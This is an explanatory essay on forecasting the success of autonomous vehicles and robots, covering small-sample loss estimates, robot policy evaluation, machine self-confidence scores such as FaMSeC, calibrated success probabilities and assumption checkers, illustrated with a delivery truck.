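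Three of the centre's experts estimated that such a collision had a 58% chance of causing a loss. The team added it to the record and fitted a smooth survival curve, S(r) = exp(−(r/3055)^0.5716), with r in kilometres. The 9% risk that the director accepted for two more missions follows from this curve if each mission's 100 kilometres include the 48 kilometres of monitored travel. If the 100 kilometres under the ice come after the monitored stretch, the curve gives about 8% per mission and 15% for both. The missions covered 157 and 167 kilometres in total, so the higher figure seems closer to what the submarine did.

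Autosub3 survived all six trips, covering 510 kilometres under the glacier. Six trips without a loss are consistent with a loss rate as high as 39% per trip, so they can't show whether the estimates were accurate.

### The loss of Ran

In 2022, a Swedish submarine called Ran spent 27 days surveying the underside of Antarctica's Dotson Ice Shelf and travelled more than 1,000 kilometres, according to the University of Gothenburg's *A whole new view on glacier melting in Antarctica*. The team returned in January 2024 to repeat the surveys, but Ran disappeared after completing one dive under Dotson, according to the University of Houston's *A New View of How the Ocean Melts Antarctica’s Ice Shelves*. The vehicle, the work and the region were the same as in 2022, which is about as close a match as field research allows. Anna Wåhlin, who led the work, said that more than 40 missions under ice had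 given the team confidence.

Forty clean missions are consistent with a loss rate of up to 7.2% per mission. At that rate, the chance of losing the vehicle within the next ten missions is 53%. Even the Beta calculation with a = b = 1 gives a 20% chance. So the loss doesn't show that the record was misleading or that the team was wrong to launch.

The team had also taken precautions. The University of Gothenburg's *Underwater vehicle gone missing under a glacier* describes a series of dives that began near the seabed outside the ice and gradually moved close to the underside of the ice. On the expedition's last planned dive, Ran vanished after a long journey under the ice, and nobody knows why. Wåhlin said the researchers had known this was "a likely end for Ran".

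Ran II, the replacement for the lost AUV Ran, is due in the winter of 2026/27. The University of Gothenburg's *Replacement for lost AUV Ran is on its way* says Ran II will have the same capacity, with better navigation and more robust decision support for emergencies. Because of these changes, Ran's 40 missions will be only a partial guide to how Ran II performs.

### Learning more from a few tests

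Researchers who test robots that use learned policies also work from few runs. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of robot hands, estimates that it takes about 100 real runs to measure a success rate to within ten percentage points, but many studies use 10 to 60.

Researchers can save runs by stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough. With an ordinary statistical test, however, looking at the results, adding more runs and testing again raises the risk of a false conclusion. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, designed a test for comparing two policies that lets researchers check the results repeatedly, up to a maximum number of runs fixed in advance. It needed up to 32% fewer runs than the best existing methods. The same test can compare one policy in two sets of conditions, so operators could use it to check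 whether dry runs and wet runs belong in the same reference class, although a short test may miss a real difference.

Partial scores also provide more information than a pass or fail. In one robot-arm experiment, a failed grasp scored 0.25, a successful grasp 0.5 and a completed task 1. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites a case in which it took 80 pass-or-fail trials to establish a difference between policies, but only 18 trials with a continuous score. In *Beyond Binary Success*, Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026) combined detailed scores with early stopping and needed up to 70% fewer trials than standard fixed-size tests. The Autosub team similarly counted each fault as a fraction of a loss.

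These methods mainly help engineers choose between versions of a system, but a dispatcher needs to know whether one version is good enough to launch. The better of two trucks may still be below the launch threshold. An average score also differs from the probability of success. A truck that always gets 80% of the way to its destination has an average score of 0.8 but a zero probability of completing a delivery.

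Simulation can help estimate the success rate itself. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) ran the same tests on a real robot arm and in simulation, then used the difference to correct a larger set of simulated results. Suppose a truck succeeds in 85% of a large set of simulated runs. In a smaller set of runs done both ways, it succeeds 90% of the time in simulation and 80% on the road. Subtracting that 10-point gap gives a corrected estimate of 85 − 10 = 75%, just below the threshold.

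With 60 real tests, this method reduced the number of real trials needed by more than 25% when the simulated and real results were closely related (a correlation of 0.72), but it gave no reduction when they were unrelated. In one check with up to 50,000 simulations, the estimate stopped becoming more precise after about 5,000, because the remaining uncertainty came from the 60 real tests.

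## Forecasting a run by simulating it

A truck's delivery record is a poor guide to how it will perform on a map it has never driven. If its software has a world model, it can simulate thousands of runs on the new map before the truck leaves. The resulting distribution of outcomes is specific to this map, these starting points and this policy, so nobody has to decide which past runs are relevant. However, errors in the world model affect every simulated run.

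### From hand-coded limits to computed scores

Researchers call a system's calculated estimate of its own ability "machine self-confidence". Israelsen and colleagues define it as the system's assessment of whether it can achieve its assigned goals, allowing for uncertainty about the world, its own state, its reasoning and its ability to carry out its plans.

Hutchins, Cummings and colleagues introduced the idea in 2015. In their scheme, human experts judged each of a system's capabilities and recorded by hand where and when it was likely to fail. An engineer might, for example, assign the truck low confidence on any network with more than 15 intersections. The drawback, as Israelsen and Ahmed (2022) point out in *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment*, is that experts have to assign a value in advance to every scenario the system could meet.

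In the same year, Kuter and Miller proposed computing confidence from the plan itself. Their method applies to planners that break a large task into smaller ones. It searches for events that would defeat the plan, then checks whether the planner could repair the plan. A route that depends on a single bridge would do badly on this test if there were no other crossing. The method relies on a fixed store of knowledge, so Israelsen and colleagues consider it suitable only for well-understood environments and tasks.

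*Towards Self-Confidence in Autonomous Systems* (Sweet, Ahmed, Kuter and Miller) followed in 2016. *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system* (Conlon, Acharya and colleagues, 2025) cites that paper and the work of Hutchins and colleagues for a broader view of self-confidence, which also covers whether the system's models of uncertainty, and the actions it derives from them, suit the task.

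Also in 2016, Matthew Aitken and colleagues at the University of Colorado Boulder set out the approach that became Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, or FaMSeC. It divides self-confidence into five factors:

- *Alignment with user intent:* did the software turn the dispatcher's instructions into the right task?
- *Model and data validity:* is the world model close enough to the real roads and the real gang?
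- *Solver quality:* is the planner good enough for this task? (The planner-quality score measures this.)
- *Outcome assessment:* how good are the results likely to be if the truck follows its policy?
- *Historical performance and experience:* what do earlier runs of this and similar tasks suggest?

Each factor should respond to different changes. For instance, a tighter deadline lowers the outcome assessment, and giving the planner more samples raises solver quality. Israelsen and colleagues suggest reporting the factors side by side or only the lowest, but have not settled on a way to combine them. The outcome assessment takes the task, the world model and the policy as given, so it means little if any of them is badly wrong.

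### Calculating the outcome score

The outcome score summarizes the simulated results as a number between −1 and 1. Suppose the computer simulates ten runs, and the dispatcher's competence standard, z*, is a total reward of zero. Given the truck's rewards, meeting that standard means delivering within ten steps.

| Result | Runs | Total reward | Excess above z* | Shortfall below z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
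| Delivery after 4 steps | 3 | 600 | 600 | 0 |
| Delivery after 6 steps | 2 | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| Delivery after 12 steps | 1 | −200 | 0 | 200 |
| Capture after 2 steps | 2 | −1200 | 0 | 1200 |
| Capture after 4 steps | 2 | −1400 | 0 | 1400 |

The calculation then has three steps:

1. Average the excess over all ten runs, counting zero for runs that fell short. This is the upper partial moment, UPM = (3 × 600 + 2 × 400)/10 = 260.
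2. Average the shortfall over all ten runs in the same way. This is the lower partial moment, LPM = (200 + 2 × 1200 + 2 × 1400)/10 = 540.
3. Compute the score, (UPM − LPM)/(UPM + LPM) = −280/800 = −0.35.

Israelsen and colleagues derive this formula by using an S-shaped curve to map the ratio UPM/LPM, which ranges from zero to infinity, onto a bounded scale. They include a setting that makes the curve steeper, and the formula above uses its default value. The score is 1 if every run beats the standard, −1 if every run falls short, and 0 if the average excess equals the average shortfall.

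For each run, the excess minus the shortfall equals the result minus the standard. UPM − LPM is therefore the average result minus z*, and UPM + LPM is the average distance from z*. So the score is positive exactly when the average result exceeds the standard.

This means that the score can reproduce the launch threshold if it uses the dispatcher's payoffs instead of the planner's rewards. With a gain of 10 for success, a loss of 40 for failure and a cost of 2 for cancelling, the natural standard is −2, the result of not launching. A success is then 12 above the standard and a failure 38 below it, so

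score = (12p − 38(1 − p))/(12p + 38(1 − p)).

The score is zero at p = 0.76, the launch threshold, and rises to 0.12 at p = 0.8 and 0.48 at p = 0.9, so launching whenever it is above zero is the same as following the expected-value rule. If the score is calculated with the planner's rewards and a standard of zero, its sign is not tied to the dispatcher's stakes in this way.

### Why the average reward is not enough

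Israelsen and colleagues object to reporting only the average reward, which a planner already estimates for its policy, because an average doesn't show how widely the results vary or how bad and how likely the worst ones are. If the truck has an even chance of delivering after four steps (a reward of 600) or being caught after four steps (−1400), the average is −400, which is 1000 away from either result.

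The reward numbers also have no fixed meaning. Engineers adjust them until the vehicle behaves well, and multiplying them all by ten would change the average without changing what the vehicle does. The outcome score would stay the same if the standard were multiplied by ten too.

The planner's rewards are designed to produce a policy, but the person judging the run may want something else. Israelsen and colleagues therefore call the outcome score a "meta-utility". It measures how well the planner's choices meet that person's standard, and the planner doesn't use it to choose actions.

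The score's form draws on cumulative prospect theory, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's account of how people judge uncertain outcomes. People compare results with a reference point, weigh losses more heavily than gains and give too much weight to the probability of extreme results. These tendencies are hard to measure for each user, so Israelsen and colleagues turned to a ratio that financial analysts use to compare investments. The ratio treats gains above a target separately from losses below it, and a more general version can reproduce the usual prospect-theory formulas.

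Their version keeps only the reference point. It counts a point of shortfall the same as a point of excess and uses the probabilities unchanged. For a dispatcher who weighs losses twice as heavily as gains, the ten-run example would have an LPM of 1080 and a score of −0.61 instead of −0.35.

Israelsen and colleagues would also like a policy with a higher expected reward to get a higher outcome score, but this doesn't always happen. A policy that always beats the standard by 1 point scores 1, while a policy with an even chance of beating it by 25 or missing it by 5 scores only 0.67, despite averaging 10 points above the standard. Someone using the score to choose between them would pick the first, which has a tenth of the average gain. That might suit a very cautious dispatcher, but the planner is trying to maximise expected reward.

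### The score is not a probability

The 25-or-minus-5 case comes from Israelsen and colleagues, who interpret its score as meaning that the system is "fairly likely" to beat the standard, although its chance is only 50%. A run with a 90% chance of beating the standard by 1 and a 10% chance of missing it by 9 scores zero, because 0.9 × 1 = 0.1 × 9. A dispatcher who read the scores as chances of success would wrongly rank this second run below the first.

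The ranking depends on how much weight the calculation gives to the size of each excess or shortfall. Israelsen and colleagues use a general formula that raises each size to a power before averaging. A power of 0 counts successes and failures regardless of size, a power of 1 gives the outcome score, and a power of 2 gives extra weight to large excesses and shortfalls.

| Possible results, relative to z* | Chance of success | Power 0 | Power 1 | Power 2 |
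|---|---|---|---|---|
| +25 or −5, equally likely | 50% | 0 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| +1 (90%) or −9 (10%) | 90% | 0.80 | 0 | −0.80 |

With a power of 0, the ratio of UPM to LPM is the odds of success, p/(1 − p), and the score is always 2p − 1. A dispatcher can turn this back into a probability by adding 1 and halving the result. Israelsen and colleagues recommend it for tasks that can only succeed or fail. With a power of 1, converting the score into a probability requires more information:

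odds of success = (UPM/LPM) × (average shortfall in failed runs)/(average excess in successful runs)

In the 50% case, the odds are 5 × 5/25 = 1, or even. In the 90% case, they are 1 × 9/1 = 9, or nine to one. The score gives the dispatcher only the first term, UPM/LPM.

A score of zero is also ambiguous. The outcome score is zero for any run whose gains and losses balance on average, even if the system can predict the chance of each result very accurately. An even chance of the truck winning or losing 1 point gets the same zero as an even chance of it winning or losing 1,000. Zero therefore doesn't necessarily mean total uncertainty, as it would on a scale that Aitken proposed, according to Israelsen and Ahmed.

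A truck that always beats the standard by 1 point gets a score of 1, although Israelsen and colleagues describe that score as certainty of beating the standard by a wide margin. A score of 1 from a limited number of simulations also doesn't rule out failure. If all 25 simulated runs succeed, the failure rate in the simulation could still be as high as 11% at 95% confidence. After 1,000 runs without a failure, the upper limit is 0.3%.

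A supervisor therefore needs to know the standard, the probability of meeting it, how bad the failures are and how many runs the computer simulated. For the ten-run example, a useful report would be: "On-time delivery in 50% of simulated runs, late delivery in 10%, capture in 40%." A dispatcher who gains 10 from an on-time delivery and loses 5 from a late one or 40 from a capture can work out an average of 5 − 0.5 − 16 = −11.5. That is much worse than losing 2 by cancelling. The score of −0.35 points in the same direction, but it uses the engineers' numbers and the dispatcher can't replace them. (Ten runs would of course be too few for a real report.)

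### What the simulations show for the truck

Israelsen and colleagues simulated one case 10,000 times. The results formed one cluster for deliveries and another for captures, and the score was negative. It would probably have been negative even if deliveries had slightly outnumbered captures, because a capture falls short of the standard by much more than a delivery exceeds it. For example, if runs last four steps and delivery and capture are equally likely, the average excess is 300 and the average shortfall is 700, which gives a score of −0.4.

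They also simulated the optimal policy 1,000 times on each of the three road networks. The score was −1 on the network where the gang always catches the truck, higher but still negative on the one with a few routes, and positive on the one with several ways to escape. The score tracked the difficulty of the task, as it should, and would be useful to a dispatcher who knows nothing about the planner.

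However, a score based on total reward combines speed and evasion, which a dispatcher may want to judge separately. A truck that always evades the gang and delivers after 12 steps finishes every run with a total reward of −200 and scores −1, the same as a truck that the gang catches every time. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that their score reflects only how well the truck reaches its destination quickly, not how well it evades capture. A dispatcher with no deadline might therefore cancel a safe delivery because of a low score.

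Running more simulations reduces only the random error in the forecast. If the true success rate in the simulation is 50%, the typical error in the estimate is about 10 percentage points with 25 runs, 1.6 with 1,000 and 0.5 with 10,000. Computing time grows with the number of runs and the length of each run. More runs do not correct an error in the world model or an unsuitable standard, because these affect every run.

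### Scoring outcomes that people can rank

Generalized outcome assessment does not use the planner's rewards. The evaluator sorts the possible results into classes, numbers the classes from worst to best and chooses the lowest acceptable one as z*. Each run at or above z* contributes the number of classes by which it exceeds z*, plus one, while each run below z* contributes the number of classes by which it falls short. The extra one ensures that a run that exactly meets z* counts as a success.

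For the truck, the classes might be:

1. capture (10% of simulated runs)
2. late delivery (20%)
3. on-time delivery with damaged doughnuts (30%)
4. on-time delivery with intact doughnuts (40%)

If class 3 is the minimum, the upper average is 1 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.1 and the lower average is 1 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.4. The score is (1.1 − 0.4)/(1.1 + 0.4) = 0.47.

A dispatcher can choose a standard of "on time, even if damaged" far more easily than one expressed as a total reward. The system can also score punctuality, damage and other kinds of outcome separately, so a fast delivery can't make up for ruined doughnuts.

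But numbering the classes adds assumptions. In this list, a capture is only twice as far below the standard as a late delivery, although it may cost the company eight times as much. The score also depends on the number of classes. If the evaluator splits class 4 equally into "on time" and "early", the score rises from 0.47 to 0.53, although the truck performs as before. With only two classes, success and failure, the score is again 2p − 1, which here is 0.4.

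### A drone with a learned world model

Engineers can write down the truck's transition probabilities because it has only five moves and a small map. Nobody can do that for a light aircraft in wind, because its position, speed and orientation change continuously. One solution is to train a neural network to predict what the aircraft will do next. Conlon, Acharya and colleagues did this for surveillance drones in *Generalizing Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), and their 2025 study extended it to a mission with several targets.

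The simulated drone, which had a wingspan of 2.6 metres, had to visit as many of six targets as it could in 60 seconds. Before takeoff, its supervisor might want to know how much battery it would have left, how soon it would reach its first target and how many targets it would visit.

To build the world model, the researchers recorded 40,000 one-minute simulated flights with random control inputs. They then trained the network to predict the drone's state up to ten seconds ahead, including its position, movement and battery level. In flight, the planner used the network to predict the results of many possible action sequences and picked the one with the best predicted reward. The drone carried out only the first action before the planner started again from the new situation.

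The researchers simulated 25 missions in calm air and 25 in a steady wind of about 7 metres per second.

| Outcome | Calm: average (standard deviation) | Wind: average (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Battery left at the end | 52% (23) | 27% (23) |
| Time to first target | 17 s (4) | 16 s (8) |
| Targets visited | 3 (0) | 2.5 (1) |

An average alone would have been misleading. On average, the drone reached its first target slightly sooner in the wind, because the wind sometimes carried it there faster, but in other windy runs it took until the last few seconds of the mission. It almost always visited three targets in calm air, but anywhere from zero to four in the wind.

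Conlon and colleagues turned the scores into labels, from "very bad" (below −0.5) to "very good" (above 0.5). The label for finishing with at least 40% of the battery was "very good" in calm air and "very bad" in the wind. For visiting at least three targets, it was "very good" in calm air but only around the middle of the scale in the wind. In both conditions, the label was "very good" for reaching the first target within 20 seconds and "very bad" for visiting four or more targets. The supervisor could also ask about other standards. Lowering the battery requirement to 10% made the label "very good" in both conditions, and raising it to 70% made it "very bad" in both.

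The score behind these labels doesn't measure the chance of success, although the researchers explain the labels that way, with the middle one meaning that success and failure are equally likely. Suppose half of all missions end with 70% of the battery left and half with 35%, and the supervisor requires 40%. The score is 0.72, or "very good", although the drone misses the standard half the time. If instead 90% of missions end with 41% left and the rest with 10%, the score is −0.25, or "bad". A supervisor choosing between these two drones by label alone would launch the less reliable one.

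The difference in average battery level is too large to be due to chance, but 25 runs are too few to show reliably whether a success rate near a launch threshold is above or below it. The researchers also varied the drone's initial orientation and speed from run to run, so some of the spread comes from conditions that a supervisor might know before a real launch.

It is unclear how much the study shows about forecasting with a learned model, because the paper gives two accounts of where its 25 missions came from. According to the text, they ran in Gazebo, a widely used robot simulator, and the drone used the learned model only to choose its actions. A diagram instead shows the learned model generating the missions. If they ran in Gazebo, the forecast used the same simulator that stood in for the real world, so it could hardly have been wrong about the physics. If the learned model generated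 them, small errors could have built up, since each 60-second mission went well beyond the ten seconds for which the researchers had trained the model. Either way, the researchers compared forecasts for two wind conditions and did not check them against real flights.

Simulating each set of 25 missions took about 47 seconds on a laptop, and calculating the scores took less than a millisecond. That is fast enough to do before a launch, but at the same speed 1,000 missions would take about half an hour. Longer missions and more detailed simulators would also increase the time.

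### Predicting the probability of success directly

Some researchers estimate the probability that a mission will meet the supervisor's goal, rather than a score. *Will My Robot Achieve My Goals?* (Guyer and Dietterich, 2022) presents a method for tasks with a numerical result, such as total reward. The user gives a target range, and the system estimates the probability that the final result will fall within it. The paper describes this as an "autonomy contract", under which the system works alone but must alert the user if the probability drops below an agreed level, such as 0.99.

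The method learns from completed runs instead of simulating the next one step by step. It uses some of these runs to train a model that predicts the whole distribution of final results from the current situation. It uses the rest, the calibration runs, to check whether the model's predictions are systematically too high or too low. This second stage is a form of conformal prediction, which uses errors on past cases to correct predictions for new ones.

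Suppose the model predicts a 40% chance that the truck will finish below zero. The method checks where each calibration run's actual result fell in the distribution the model had predicted for it. If the predictions were accurate, 40% of the results would be in the lowest 40% of their predicted distributions. If 48% were, the model has been too optimistic, and the corrected chance of finishing below zero is 48%. The truck's chance of meeting the standard is therefore 52%, not 60%. For a target with both a lower and an upper limit, the method corrects the probability of finishing below each limit and subtracts the smaller from the larger.

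Guyer and Dietterich tested the method on two simulated tasks, a battle in the video game StarCraft II and a programme to control invasive tamarisk trees along a river. For each task, they used 2,500 runs to train the model, 2,500 to correct it and 5,000 to test it. The predicted probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by an average of 1.3 percentage points for the battle and 0.4 for the river.

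These small gaps are less impressive than they look because Guyer and Dietterich chose target ranges that contained the middle 80% of results. A forecaster who said "80%" every time would also have had almost no gap, without helping to tell good runs from bad ones. The method was more informative than that, since many of its predictions moved close to 0 or 1 as a run went on. But Guyer and Dietterich did not measure how much the correction improves on the uncorrected model, leaving that to later work.

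The method also has a mathematical guarantee, which holds for any number of calibration runs. The guarantee applies on average over many runs from the same source, not to a particular map, starting point or target range. If all the calibration runs took place on small road networks, it doesn't cover a delivery on a large one. The runs can come from a simulator, as they did in the tests, but the corrected probabilities then describe success in that simulator. If the simulator makes the gang too slow, the forecasts can be well calibrated for the simulated gang and still overstate the chance of escaping the real one.

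*Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026) applies similar ideas to vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Its method trains a separate predictor to estimate, from the run so far, whether the robot will complete the task. If success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0, the average future reward equals the probability of success, so the usual objection to reporting an average doesn't apply.

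The method flags a run as a likely failure when the predicted chance of failure exceeds a limit that changes over time. The researchers set this limit using successful runs held out of the training data, and they can adjust how readily it triggers. Because it comes from successful runs, the limit controls how often the system stops a run that would have succeeded, but not how many failures it misses. It also does not depend on what a success or a failure is worth. To decide whether to launch, the dispatcher would need the predicted probability itself at the start of the run, to compare with the launch threshold.

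## Checking the planner, the model and the goal behind the forecast

A forecast predicts what will happen if the truck follows a particular policy in a particular world model, so a poor forecast doesn't always mean that the road network is difficult. Israelsen and colleagues tested two policies on the easiest of their three networks, which has several escape routes. The outcome score was positive when the truck followed a policy that the planner had finished computing. They also simulated the truck with an unconverged policy, which results when a planner has to stop before finding the best moves. Every run then ended with a total reward below zero, so the score was −1, the same as on the network where the gang always catches the truck.

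The −1 was correct for the unfinished policy, and the dispatcher should not launch in either case, but the next step depends on what caused the −1. If the map is hopeless, more computing won't help, and the dispatcher can cancel, pick another destination or wait for the gang to move. If the planner ran out of time, the dispatcher should let it finish, or have someone run it on a faster computer, and then get a new forecast.

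Letting the planner finish is often worth a short delay. In the earlier example, a success gains 10, a failure loses 40 and cancelling loses 2. Suppose the delay loses another 1, and the finished policy will have either a 0.9 chance of success, which makes launching worth 5, or a chance so poor that the dispatcher cancels. Waiting is then better than cancelling immediately if the chance of the good result is more than one in seven. To judge that chance, the dispatcher needs to know whether the planner or the map caused the −1.

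### Comparing the planner with a stronger one

For the planner-quality score, Israelsen and colleagues compare the truck's planner with a reference planner that has more time, memory or processing power than the truck has on board. The best possible policy would be the ideal reference, but if the truck could compute that policy, it would use it.

They compare two planners by the total rewards from simulated runs, since any policy can be simulated. They also considered checking whether both planners assign the same value to each situation, and counting how many situations each policy covers. Neither method works well for planners of different kinds. An approximate planner may examine only the situations that the truck can reach from its present position, and a policy that covers every situation can still be bad.

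Running the reference planner before every delivery would take too long. Other researchers had already trained models to predict how long an algorithm will take on a new problem, and Israelsen and colleagues adapted the idea to predict how well the reference planner will do:

1. Before the truck enters service, engineers run the reference planner on many tasks and simulate the results.
2. They train a model to predict the average and spread of those results from features of the task, such as the number of intersections.
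3. Before a delivery, the truck's computer simulates runs with its own planner and works out their average and spread.
4. The model predicts what the reference planner would have achieved on the same task, and the computer compares the two.

The comparison uses the Hellinger distance, H, which measures how little two distributions overlap. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. For two bell-shaped distributions,

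H² = 1 − √(2σ₁σ₂/(σ₁² + σ₂²)) × exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)²/(4(σ₁² + σ₂²)))

where μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation for the truck's planner, and μ₂ and σ₂ are those for the reference.

A distance doesn't show which planner is better or whether the difference matters. If one planner always earns about 1 point and the other about 2, their results barely overlap, but the gap is trivial when rewards on other tasks run from −1,000 to 1,000. Israelsen and colleagues therefore add a sign and a scale:

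q = ±√(|μ₁ − μ₂|/R) × H

R is the difference between the highest and lowest rewards in the training data. The sign is positive if the truck's planner has the higher mean and negative if it has the lower one. A last step converts q to a scale from 0 to 2:

planner-quality score = 2/(1 + e^(−5q))

A score of 1 means the two planners do equally well, and a lower score means the truck's planner is worse. A score above 1 is possible only if the reference planner is not the best possible one.

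Suppose the truck's planner averages −400 on a map where the model predicts an average of 200 for the reference. Both have a standard deviation of 800, and R is 3,000. The distributions overlap heavily, so H is only 0.26. The gap between the means is a fifth of R, so q = −√0.2 × 0.26 = −0.117 and the score is 0.72.

These formulas differ in two places from those in the 2025 preprint, which do not fit the behaviour its text describes. The preprint subtracts the truck's mean from the reference's, so a better planner would get a lower score. It also divides q by 5 instead of multiplying. The 2018 paper by Israelsen and colleagues has the subtraction the right way round but still divides by 5. Dividing would keep the score between 0.90 and 1.10 unless the two means were further apart than R. But both papers include an example with a score of 0.667 and a range of 5, which would require means at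 least 60 apart if q were divided by 5. With the preprint's formulas, the inferior planner in the −400 example would score 1.01.

Even with the right formulas, the score ignores differences in risk when the averages are equal. A planner that always breaks even and one that has an equal chance of gaining or losing 1,000 points would score 1 against each other, because q is zero whenever the means match, even though the owner of an irreplaceable truck would strongly prefer the first.

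### The truck experiments

The planners in the experiments used Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many sequences of moves from the truck's current position and picks the next move that leads to the best results. Engineers choose how many moves ahead it simulates. Israelsen and colleagues simulated the reference directly for the comparisons on 13 and 45 intersections, so those comparisons tested the score but not the learned model.

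More foresight did not always help. On the larger map, only the planners that looked 22 and 28 moves ahead matched the reference, which looked 25 ahead. But the planner that looked one move ahead scored 0.83 and seems to have done better than those that looked 4 to 19 ahead. Israelsen and colleagues suggest that a moderate amount of foresight made the truck hesitate in order to avoid the gang, and each step of hesitation reduced its reward. So a dispatcher can't assume that a little more computing time will produce a slightly better policy.

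Later experiments used the learned model to predict the results of a reference planner that looked eight moves ahead, and varied how often the truck reached its intended intersection. When it did so only a quarter of the time, a planner that looked three moves ahead was slightly better than the reference. When it did so three-quarters of the time, the same planner was slightly worse. A planner that looked one move ahead was moderately worse in the first case and much worse in the second. This makes sense because planning far ahead is less useful if the truck rarely follows the plan.

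The largest test used 500 random road networks with 8 to 35 intersections. Israelsen and colleagues plotted the outcome score against the planner-quality score for 341 of them, leaving out 159 that had too many roads to be readable or had the truck starting right beside its destination or the gang. They simulated one delivery on each network and counted it as a success if the total reward was at least zero. Successes were more common where both scores were high. The researchers settled the formulas before making the plot, so they did not adjust the scores to fit it. But the deliveries came from the same kind of simulation as the scores, so the plot doesn't show how well the scores would predict success on real roads.

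It is also weak evidence for the planner-quality score in particular. The learned model's only inputs were the number of intersections and how reliably the truck went where it was directed. Neither showed where the truck and the gang started, although the paper acknowledges that such features probably matter. Suppose the gang starts between the truck and its destination, so that even the reference planner would average −400. The model might still predict 200, the average for maps of that size. A truck planner as good as the reference would then score 0.72, and the dispatcher would wait for more computing that couldn't help.

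This may have happened in the 500-network test. According to the paper, Israelsen and colleagues calculated both scores using the reference planner. If so, they compared the reference planner with predictions of its own results, and any score other than 1 reflected a prediction error rather than a weak planner. A dispatcher should therefore ask whether the engineers trained the model on the features that make this particular map hard.

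### The world model, the goal and past experience

For the three factors that still lack a formula, Israelsen and colleagues describe what a check should do and which existing methods might help.

Checking the world model is the closest to being practical. If the truck has kept logs of earlier runs, statisticians can calculate how likely the model would have been to produce them. For example, the model may assume that the truck reaches the intersection it aims for 70% of the time. If the logs show 60 successes in 100 attempts, the model is probably too optimistic, because it would produce 60 or fewer only about 2% of the time. Six successes in ten attempts would be weak evidence of this, since the model would produce six or fewer 35% of the time.

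This check has a gap on the truck's first delivery in a new town, because there are no logs from those roads or of that gang. Israelsen and colleagues suggest measuring the difference between simulation and reality in other ways, or using formal methods, which are mathematical proofs about what a model allows. A proof might show that the truck can always reach some escape route with at least a given probability. They have not built such a check for the truck. Conlon and colleagues have combined the outcome score with one kind of model check, but they use the combination to detect surprising events after the mission starts.

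Israelsen and colleagues distinguish *correctness* from *coverage* when assessing the match with the user's intent. Correctness means that the rewards reflect what the dispatcher prefers. Existing methods that infer people's preferences from their choices could help test this. They might show, for example, that the truck's heavy penalty for delay doesn't suit a dispatcher who cares mainly about the cargo.

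Coverage is the extent to which the task description includes everything that matters. If the description doesn't record potholes or the condition of the doughnuts, no choice of rewards can make the planner protect the doughnuts. Israelsen and colleagues know of no method for measuring coverage. They list some properties a measure should have, such as improving when engineers add a relevant variable, and speculate that language models could question users about their goals. Until such a measure exists, the dispatcher can at least ask which of their requirements the software takes into account.

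Past experience can reveal things missing from the world model. In one of the paper's examples, high fuel prices lead the gang either to give up a chase after a fixed number of steps or to wait in ambush where escape is difficult. The truck's designers may not have known this, but another delivery company might. Israelsen and colleagues would let such experience override the other scores. Calculating its weight raises the same reference-class problem as counting past deliveries, and they don't say how to do it.

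### How the checks depend on each other

The outcome score depends on the policy, the policy depends on the world model, and the model and its rewards depend on whether the engineers understood the task. A poor outcome score is therefore no reason to doubt the planner-quality score, but a poor world model is a reason to doubt both. Comparing the planner with the reference planner won't reveal a poor world model, because both use the same one. Both could be excellent at evading the simulated gang even if the real gang behaves very differently.

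Improving one factor can also make another worse. If engineers divide each road into shorter segments, the model may describe the truck's movements more accurately, but the planner has more positions to consider. Without more computing time, it may produce a worse policy.

Israelsen and colleagues go further, saying that the outcome score can be trusted only if the planner is good. That seems too strong when the truck will follow exactly the simulated policy. If the world model is accurate and a clumsy policy succeeds in 90% of simulated runs, it should succeed about 90% of the time on the road. A low planner-quality score then means only that a better policy exists. Their warning matters more if the truck will replan on the way with less computing time than it had in the simulations, because it may then follow a worse policy than the one in the forecast.

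Reporting only the lowest score, one suggested way to summarise the factors, is risky because the factors have different scales. An outcome score of 0.3 is above the middle of its scale, while a planner-quality score of 0.5 is well below the middle of its own. A dispatcher who saw only the lower number, the outcome score, would miss the weak planner.

*Self-assessment of Proficiency of Intelligent Systems* draws similar dependencies as a graph, with an arrow from each element to those that depend on it. Everything else in the graph depends on the world, the physical robot and the goal. Treating the robot separately is useful for a dispatcher, because a mechanic can inspect worn brakes directly. In the five-factor scheme, worn brakes would appear only as a mismatch between the world model and reality.

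### Checking the designers' assumptions

Assumption-alignment tracking starts from the assumptions that designers make when they write a robot's software. Cao and colleagues argue that the robot performs well when these assumptions hold and becomes less predictable when they don't. In their method, the designers list the assumptions and write a small program, called a checker, to test each one, instead of scoring the planner.

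In one study, a simulated robot had to reach its charger within a time limit, using an overhead camera. Its software built a map, planned a route and controlled the wheels. For these three jobs, Cao and colleagues listed 15 assumptions, including:

- The robot is blue, the charger is red and nothing else has those colours.
- Nothing in the world moves except the robot.
- The planner can find a route within 1,500 attempts.
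- The robot moves and turns at the expected speeds.

Some assumptions are hard to test and others are easy to overlook, so the designers also write progress checkers. In this study, the checkers measured the robot's average speed and how much of the distance it had covered. If the robot is falling behind, something is wrong even if every listed assumption seems to hold.

The system then converts the checkers' readings into a probability of success. It starts with the planner's own estimate of the time remaining, which is right only if all the assumptions hold, and adjusts it:

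predicted total time = time so far + estimated time remaining × η

The multiplier η comes from earlier runs. The system finds the moments in those runs when the checkers' readings were most like the current ones and looks up how much longer the rest of each run took than the planner had estimated. Closer matches get more weight. The probability of success is the total weight of the matches that predict arrival within the time limit.

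For example, suppose the truck's planner estimates 20 minutes for a delivery due in 30. Four earlier moments match the current readings, with multipliers of 1.1, 1.3, 1.4 and 1.8 and weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Applying these multipliers to the estimate gives arrival times of 22, 26, 28 and 36 minutes. The first three are in time, so the probability of success is the sum of their weights, 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.9. The dispatcher can compare this probability directly with the launch threshold, which the outcome score doesn't allow.

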